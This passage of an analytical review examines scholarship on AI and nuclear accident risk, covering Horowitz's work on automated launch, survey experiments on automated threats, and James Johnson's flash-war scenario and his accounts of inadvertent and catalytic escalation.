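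The officer's beliefs about how likely an attack is matter just as much. If the two countries are in a crisis, and one check in 1,000 coincides with an attack, the same alarm from a single sensor is real about 91% of the time. A program like VRYAN could therefore do harm without raising any alarm, because persuading leaders that an attack was likely would make them far more likely to believe the next false warning.

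### Which states will accept the risk?

Horowitz and colleagues predict that states will accept more accident risk when they doubt their second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Such a state might lose its whole arsenal if it missed a warning, so it has more reason to tolerate false alarms and to speed up its launch procedures with automation than a state that is sure it could still retaliate.

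Dead Hand fits the paper's idea, given the Soviet fear of a first strike, but the paper uses the case to explain that idea, so it is hardly an independent test. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, also fits, because President Putin described it as a response to American missile defences. It is less clear how much risky automation Poseidon involves, since Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own targets.

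The United States, which has long been confident of its ability to retaliate, has been more reluctant to automate. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. Americans who disagree tend to think the deterrent is in danger. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), called in 2019 for an American version of Dead Hand because new weapons were cutting the time available to respond.

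China is a mixed case. It has invested heavily in AI that helps commanders make decisions, partly for fear of missing an attack, but it endorsed human control at Lima in 2024. Horowitz names North Korea and "even Pakistan" as states that might be tempted to automate, but gives no example of either automating a launch decision, and Pakistan has also endorsed human control. Such statements are easy to make, so they do not refute the prediction, but they leave it with little support outside Russia.

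A government that fears a first strike can delegate launch authority to officers rather than machines, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Autocrats may instead want automation because they distrust their own soldiers, as Horowitz argues. The Soviet Union was both insecure and autocratic, so one cannot tell from Dead Hand whether insecurity or autocracy mattered more.

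The prediction is also hard to test because it depends on what leaders believe, and an analyst who sees a state automating can always say afterwards that its leaders must have felt insecure. Horowitz and colleagues thought drones were unlikely to expose missile submarines, since an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the submarines at once while relying on slow, short-range underwater communications. But they warned that a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed might raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

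### Can a state make an automated threat believable?

A state might also automate retaliation to frighten its opponents, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to force the other driver to swerve. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that this would work with software, because an opponent cannot see what the code will do. The state would have less room to back down and gain nothing in return.

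Schwartz and Horowitz later ran three survey experiments on a related question, two with the British public and one with British members of parliament (MPs). Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's sensors detected the NATO action. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

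| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons (automated compared with non-automated threat) | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |

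The second and third surveys used milder wording, without a line saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, which may explain part of the weaker effect. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39% after the automated one, so making the threat explicit raised their estimate more than automating it did.

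Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to give way without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Either is possible, but the effect was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

These results only partly answer the doubt from 2019. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, which removes the problem that Horowitz and colleagues had raised. The experiments show that an automated threat might have some extra force if a state could prove that it was real. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty on this point could weaken the threat. They have since made the argument to a policy audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

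In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken Russian launch by more than 13 percentage points. A government that wants to frighten its opponent may welcome that fear and so have a reason to leave the danger in place. Accidents did not have this role in Sagan's cases. The MPs saw no significant difference in accident risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because the MPs have more faith in military testing.

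### How the argument changed

Horowitz now puts more weight on timing. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and with experience their trust comes to match how well it performs. The period of distrust has its own risks. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were available, and officers today might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. In missile warning, though, slightly too much distrust may be useful because it guards against automation bias.

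This is a sensible correction to the 2019 paper, whose main concern was too much trust. But it is hard to see how missile-warning officers would ever reach the final stage. They can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms, but not how it handles a large nuclear attack, because there has never been one.

Horowitz is also more doubtful about the worst scenarios, because "militaries want their systems to work" and want to keep control of them. Sagan's history suggests that this is less reassuring than it sounds, since the officers who rewired their missiles at Malmstrom also wanted the system to work, in the sense of launching when needed. In 2019 the safety record was a reason to doubt the bureaucracies, but the 2026 article leaves the question more open. Readers who think that luck prevented nuclear war will see AI as inherently risky, while those who trust planning and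 training may find the risk manageable.

Depp and Scharre turned the 2019 concerns into questions for the Pentagon. They asked whether it would be acceptable for a person simply to pass on an algorithm's recommendation to the president, how much of the underlying data people should have to review, and whether there should be two independent AI systems, as Boulanin and colleagues had proposed. They also urged the United States to reject any Dead Hand of its own and to keep nuclear weapons off drones that can return to base. Such a drone can be sent on patrol before anyone decides to attack, so whether it then attacked or returned would depend on its communications and onboard software. In 2017 Army operators lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

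Two years later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The Pentagon was mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had already used such tools in operations in Iran. For now, American military AI does work closer to VRYAN's than to Dead Hand's. Scharre and Depp also welcomed the Lima statement as a first step.

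## How does James Johnson think AI could turn an accident into nuclear war?

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, is more interested in how accidents in nuclear forces grow than in how they begin, which was Sagan's question. In *AI and the Bomb* and related articles, he argues that even a small mishap could lead to nuclear war if it happens in a crisis where both sides already expect the worst and have little time to check what happened.

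Johnson worries mainly about AI that advises leaders and AI that makes conventional weapons faster and better at finding nuclear forces. He does not expect AI alone to turn an accident into nuclear war. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he writes that AI in isolation is unlikely to be a "strategic game changer", and he notes a broad consensus against letting machines make launch decisions.

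### The flash war

Johnson's book opens with a fictional war between the United States and China in June 2025. The war lasts less than two hours, according to Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). Johnson's 2022 article gives a minute-by-minute version. Tension over Taiwan is high, and each government has started using an AI adviser before it finished testing it, for fear of falling behind the other.

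| Time | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with and sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel that is spying in Taiwan's waters | Apparently an accident, though Johnson does not say what went wrong |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations spread beyond Beijing's ability to contain them | Deliberate deception by unnamed actors |
| 07:15 | Hackers target US and Taiwanese military systems, Chinese military logistics systems activate automatically, and Chinese nuclear missile launchers move | A mixture of deliberate attack, working automation and unexplained movements |
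| 07:20 | The US system reports a major threat and recommends a show of force | Probably a misreading, since Johnson never states China's intentions |
| 07:25 | The White House approves an autonomous bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait | Deliberate choice |
| 07:35–07:40 | The Chinese system detects heavier US military communications and raises its estimate of the threat of a US strike | Misreading of a correct observation |
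| 07:45–07:50 | The Chinese system recommends conventional strikes on US forces, including the air base on Guam, and Chinese leaders approve them | Deliberate choice, based on the misreading |
| 07:55 | The US system warns of the coming attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike | Correct warning |
| Afterwards | The two countries exchange nuclear strikes, and millions die | Deliberate choice |

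In Johnson's scenario, only the collision looks like an accident. The last warning is correct and, unlike at NORAD, no sensor reports a missile that doesn't exist. Cross-checking the sensors would not have helped much, because the increase in communications that the Chinese system reacted to was real. People also approve every attack, so the scenario could happen even if both governments kept a promise to have a human in the loop.

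Johnson's story has two weak points. The White House approves the bomber flight in five minutes although no missile is in the air, so Johnson has to assume that leaders would keep pace with their software even when nothing physical forced them to. The American AI adviser was supposed to support non-lethal work such as logistics and energy management, yet by 07:55 it is recommending a nuclear strike. That could be the creeping automation that Horowitz and colleagues predicted, but Johnson does not explain how it happened.

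After the war, the designers cannot explain the systems' advice, and nobody has kept the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. Johnson asks whether AI caused the war and leaves the question open.

### How a conventional fight could turn nuclear

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a line that only the other side considers important. The book takes this theory from the political scientist Barry Posen, who in 1991 studied how a conventional war could become nuclear without either side planning it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation to AI.

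One of Posen's causes is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and frightens its rival, which arms in turn. AI could make this worse by helping conventional weapons find a rival's missile launchers and submarines, even if the state with those weapons has no plan to attack them. Another is the "fog of war", the confusion of fighting on incomplete information. Johnson expects AI to add to this confusion because leaders would have more data than they could check and less time to check it. The last is offensive military doctrine, because plans to strike early and deep bring conventional forces close to the enemy's nuclear forces.

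These causes can combine when conventional and nuclear forces share systems. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and several countries use the same command networks and early-warning systems for both kinds of mission. If US forces attacked a Chinese command centre to stop conventional missiles, and the centre also controlled nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them. They might then want to fire before they lost the ability. This could happen without any malfunction, and even if the Americans believed they were fighting a limited war.

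Johnson argues that inadvertent escalation depends on whether China believes a disarming attack on its missiles could work, even if it couldn't. He notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI. He also suggests that Chinese leaders who feared losing Taiwan might gamble, citing prospect theory, a finding from psychology that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

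In the book, Johnson extends the argument to private companies and calls it the "AI-security dilemma". According to Arms Control Today, commercial satellites, for example, may have military uses that worry a rival, and governments do not fully control the firms that develop AI. A government could therefore feel threatened by something its adversary neither built nor ordered.

Johnson accepts that AI could also reduce this risk. Better early warning might help China distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one, which would make a mistaken response less likely. The overall effect depends on whether leaders use the extra information to wait or to act sooner, and Johnson writes much more about them acting sooner.

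### A war started by someone else

In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party sets two nuclear-armed states against each other. During the Cold War, people feared that a small nuclear power would draw the superpowers into a war this way. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that a group unable to build nuclear weapons may now find it easier to provoke a war between countries that have them.

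In a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Johnson describes a cyberattack on early-warning satellites or radars. He thought this was probably beyond less sophisticated groups but expected AI to make it easier. A third party could also leave the sensors alone and falsify the information around them. Two of his examples, put together, would go like this:

1. During a crisis, the third party floods the internet with fake satellite images of State A's mobile nuclear launchers on the move.
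2. State B's AI-assisted intelligence system collects the images and passes them on.
3. Analysts cannot tell whether the images are genuine. Automation bias may stop them from looking hard enough.
4. State B's commanders press for a response, and its leaders order what they believe is a pre-emptive strike.

The third party could also deceive both states at once, so that each blamed the other. Johnson points out that the chain of events might stop if software exposed the forgery or State A reassured State B through a private channel.

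A forger can do more damage than a faulty chip because a forger can choose when to cause a false alarm. In the earlier crisis example, about 91% of a single sensor's alarms were real. If forgers also caused a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 checks, that share would fall to about 47%. A second sensor would not help if the same forgery reached it.

Johnson's real cases fall well short of this. In 2016, after a fake news report that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack, Pakistan's defence minister warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false. The case shows that a crude fake can fool a senior official, but a public warning is much less serious than a launch order. False stories and doctored images also inflamed the crisis between India and Pakistan in 2019. But a terrorist attack had already given Indians a reason to demand retaliation,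 so it is hard to say how much the disinformation added.

Johnson sometimes calls a war "accidental" even when a third party intends it. In his 2021 article on inadvertent escalation, he treats accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation as overlapping forms of unintentional escalation. That is reasonable, since one war may involve all three, but it means his estimate of "accident" risk covers much more than what Sagan studies.

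### What Johnson takes from Sagan

Johnson's articles make little use of Sagan's work on accidents. His article on inadvertent escalation cites three other works by Sagan but neither *The Limits of Safety* nor Perrow. It mainly uses Sagan's argument that military organisations prefer offensive plans and may push a state towards risks that do not serve its interests. A footnote adds that states with unstable civil-military relations are more prone to nuclear accidents. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022) cites *The Limits of Safety* in passing as part of the literature on accidental war, and *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) lists it in a footnote beside works by Feaver and Posen.

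Johnson uses Perrow's vocabulary. In the Modern War Institute piece, he warns of "complex interactions" within the systems that control nuclear weapons, especially those that also serve conventional forces. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), he mentions "complex and tightly coupled systems". But he does not trace such an interaction through a real system, as Sagan did with the bomb alarms and the B-52 at Thule. He comes closest when he describes how a missile submarine could pick up malware during construction or while docked for maintenance.

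Johnson bases most of his argument on deterrence theory and political psychology. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state lets a crisis become more dangerous than either side can fully control and hopes the other will back down first. Johnson thinks AI would add so much chance that the tactic would no longer be worth the risk.

Johnson also draws on research into how leaders misjudge crises. They tend to overestimate their own control of events and to see an adversary as more centralised and disciplined than it is. I think the second bias better explains how an accident could grow, because a leader who believes the adversary controls everything its forces do will assume their mistakes are deliberate. Sagan's account of the test launch from Vandenberg would have been a good example.

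Johnson admits in the 2023 article that his arguments are "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation. He describes a plausible mechanism and a few real incidents that resemble its early stages, but he lacks records of near misses like those Sagan had.

### How much can a scenario show?

Johnson uses what he calls future counterfactuals to make up for the missing evidence. He intends them to challenge the "official future", the assumptions an organisation plans around. He points out that people asked in 1913 about the chance of avoiding a world war would have answered very differently from people in 2022. Officials who have never seen a nuclear war may likewise be too confident that the future will resemble the past.

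Johnson wants such scenarios to be realistic, plausible and falsifiable, but his flash war scenario does not fully meet that standard. In it, President Tsai Ing-wen wins a third term in 2024, which Taiwan's constitution did not allow. June 2025 also passed without a war, but that does not refute the scenario, because Johnson wants policymakers to prepare for change and "not predict" it, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article*. That aim is sensible, but it means events can hardly prove the scenario wrong.

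Nor can the story show how likely such a war is. After the collision, at least seven things have to happen:

- The deception gets out of Beijing's control.
- The US system recommends a show of force.
- The White House agrees.
- The Chinese system mistakes the American response for preparation to attack.
- Chinese leaders approve a strike.
- The US system recommends nuclear weapons.
- Washington agrees.

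If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, about one such collision in 128 would end in nuclear war. Those odds are invented and probably too high, but they cover only one path to nuclear war, and a real crisis could have many others.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for a commission on military AI, Johnson (2025) moves the flash war to 2030 and makes it a conflict between China and Taiwan that turns nuclear within 48 hours. This leaves more time for diplomacy, but Johnson says both sides' systems push it aside. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and he does not say who exchanges nuclear strikes with China. In a second scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the AI on an American ship mistakes a drone reconnaissance mission for an attack and fires first. This is a much clearer machine error than any in the 2022 story. The note also cites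 a wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which both sides crossed red lines they did not know about. The wargame is better evidence for misperception than a single author's scenario, although players in a game know that nobody will die.

A review in *Arms Control Today* called *AI and the Bomb* the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years and did not challenge its evidence. It noted that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyber and space systems, which makes it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from AI itself. In *International Affairs*, Anna Nadibaidze wrote that the book was aimed at scholars but that policymakers should read it too.

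AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* challenges this kind of argument more directly. It argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision and that no data exist for training AI to fight a nuclear war. Johnson could accept the first point, since people make the fatal decisions in his own story. The disagreement is about how independently leaders would decide when they have five minutes and a machine's advice. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson says this depends partly on the leader, because someone who thinks flexibly in probabilities will treat such advice differently from someone committed to a doctrine.

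Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, builds on Johnson's idea that a system can work as intended and still misread a signal. She adds that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently, so their systems might interpret the same move in different ways. She repeats Johnson's caution that work on this subject involves speculation.

### What Johnson would do about it

Several of Johnson's proposals would mainly reduce accidents and sabotage. He wants governments to protect nuclear systems against cyberattack, test AI under extreme conditions, add backups and improve launch procedures. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, which summarises a seminar on the book, also lists authentication codes. The codes would help block unauthorised orders, but in the flash war the orders came from people authorised to give them. Johnson also recommends keeping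 nuclear systems simple, which is hard to reconcile with adding backups, as the crash at Thule showed.

To address misperception, Johnson also suggests joint wargames, a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, and talks between rivals that cover deepfakes and disinformation. In his 2025 note, he adds that several people should have to confirm any high-stakes military action, which might have helped in the flash war if it had slowed decisions. His suggestion that officials use social media to check threats independently is less convincing, because the forgers he describes would post their fakes there.

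Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make a fault in a conventional network less likely to spread to nuclear forces, and an attack on that network less likely to look like an attempt to disarm the enemy. This seems to me Johnson's best proposal, but it would probably be expensive because states would need separate networks and sensors for work they now combine. It also would not stop a leader from misreading a bomber flight.

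Johnson hopes that AI can reduce the risk, for instance by finding security flaws or helping inspectors to verify arms control agreements. Zatsepina is more doubtful. She argues that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have.
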